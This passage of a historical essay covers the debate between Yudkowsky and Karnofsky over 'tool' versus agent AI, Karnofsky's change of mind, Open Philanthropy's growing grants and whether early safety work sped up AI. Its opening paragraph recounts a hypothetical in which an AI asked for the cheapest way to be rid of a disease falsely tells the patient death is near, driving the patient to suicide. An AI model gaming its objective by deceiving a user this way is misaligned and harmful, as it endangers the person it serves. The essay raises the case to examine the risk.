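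Yudkowsky replied to the argument about tools that a program planning anything difficult can't examine every possible plan, so its answer depends on how it searches, and the user often can't check the result. It might recommend a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, and no biologist could confirm that it would work. To address this, users could require explanations that people understand and predictions that come true, but that would give the program an aim that involves the user's beliefs. He borrowed an example in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the disease is incurable and death is near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which removes the disease at no cost.

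He concluded that making a safe tool would require almost the same experts as making a safe agent. He also denied that software naturally gives advice rather than acting on its own. A car's stability control acts without the driver's permission, and trading programs buy and sell shares too quickly for anyone to approve each order.

Both sides were partly right. ChatGPT, as OpenAI first offered it to the public, was close to Karnofsky's tool. It answered questions using a language model, which is a function that predicts the next piece of a text. But within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a game developer had published AutoGPT, a program that runs the model in a loop and lets it act on its own answers. Tallinn had described such a loop twelve years earlier. AI companies now sell agents too, without the high confidence in their safety that Karnofsky expected developers to insist on.

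Karnofsky was right about the value of experiments. Companies learn how their models misbehave by testing and releasing them, and no company waits for a proof. He had also noticed that programmers often can't separate making software intelligent from making it helpful. When people rate a model's answers, they teach it both at once. As he predicted, the institute's formal theory has had little influence on how companies train their models.

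### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

The argument was still going on when Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky met in January 2014 (Muehlhauser et al. 2014). Muehlhauser said he had guessed Karnofsky's views wrongly and wanted to understand them. Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a wider category than threats to humanity's survival.

By then Karnofsky had begun to change his mind. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) and explained it at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. From 2007 to 2012 he had reasoned that if the danger were real, experts would be working on it. Since they weren't, he thought they probably had strong counterarguments that they hadn't bothered to publish, and he guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them.

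In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and began to meet people who worked on AI. Their colleagues mostly had no concrete reason for dismissing the danger, but were uninterested or afraid of not looking serious. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky considered very similar to the institute's, though more carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it got a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that giving AI the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky saw no researcher use his argument about tools. A conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that researchers had no hidden counterarguments.

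He also learned more about the technology. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, made programs much harder to inspect than he had assumed. In 2012 he had thought both outcomes unlikely.

The book's friendly reception was good evidence against Karnofsky's earlier inference about what experts privately knew, though only weak evidence that AI is dangerous. The 2009 AAAI panel had made the experts' silence look more authoritative than it was by publishing their scepticism without their reasons. Karnofsky concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the institute's staff.

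Timing mattered more the second time. During 2015 he revised his estimate of how soon to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and this made the cause more attractive to him. He didn't think he had been careless before, because he had discussed the arguments with their defenders and understood them, and it had taken new evidence to change his mind.

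### From thousands of dollars to tens of millions

Karnofsky also led Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell. It gave the institute $500,000 in 2016, although its reviewers had strong reservations about the research. Its later grants included $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. Per year, the 2020 grant was almost eight times what the institute had spent in 2011.

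Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and joined Anthropic the following year. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Early that year, one of its calls for proposals had offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety, 80 times what the Singularity Institute spent in 2011. Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for similar research in July 2025 and had increased it to £27 million by February 2026. Total spending across the field is hard to estimate, because AI companies do much of the safety work themselves and rarely publish what it costs.

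### What the early money did

Anyone who gave money in 2004 to help the institute build the first Friendly AI did not see it built. The institute cancelled its programming language, never began the main project and never finished the theory that was supposed to come first.

The money did much more for recruitment. Tallinn said the institute was the first group to make him aware of the problem, and called this its most important contribution by far. He later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Puerto Rico conference with the former Singularity Institute. The conference helped persuade Karnofsky, who then directed far larger sums to the subject. In November 2012 Christiano took part in the institute's first research workshop, five years before he and his colleagues published their method of training AI from human feedback. This fits Ord's argument that recruiting people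 is one of the best uses of early money. Astral Codex Ten describes how the "hobbyhorse of a few weird transhumanists" became a respectable field with safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.

It is much less clear that the field has reduced the danger. Yudkowsky thinks its solutions will fail, although he has as much reason as anyone to want the early work to have succeeded. The people involved are also poor judges of the question, because they kept joining one another's organisations. Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded.

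The institute may also have sped up the development of AI. The founders of DeepMind met Thiel through its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2010, and he became one of their first investors. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, partly teasing, that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy later gave OpenAI $30 million, and the interviewer in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* asked Karnofsky whether he regretted it. Even Christiano's human feedback method, which made language models better behaved, also made them useful enough to sell to millions of people.

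In 2012 Karnofsky feared that the institute would increase the risk by encouraging someone to switch on an untested superintelligence. Nobody has done so because of the institute's theory. If the institute increased the risk, it did so by making ambitious people want to build AGI, much as Amodei had warned when he talked about setting off the bomb. The size of that effect is unknown. The Toronto team whose neural network started the current boom in 2012 had no connection with the institute, so the boom would probably have come without the institute, perhaps with different companies in the lead.
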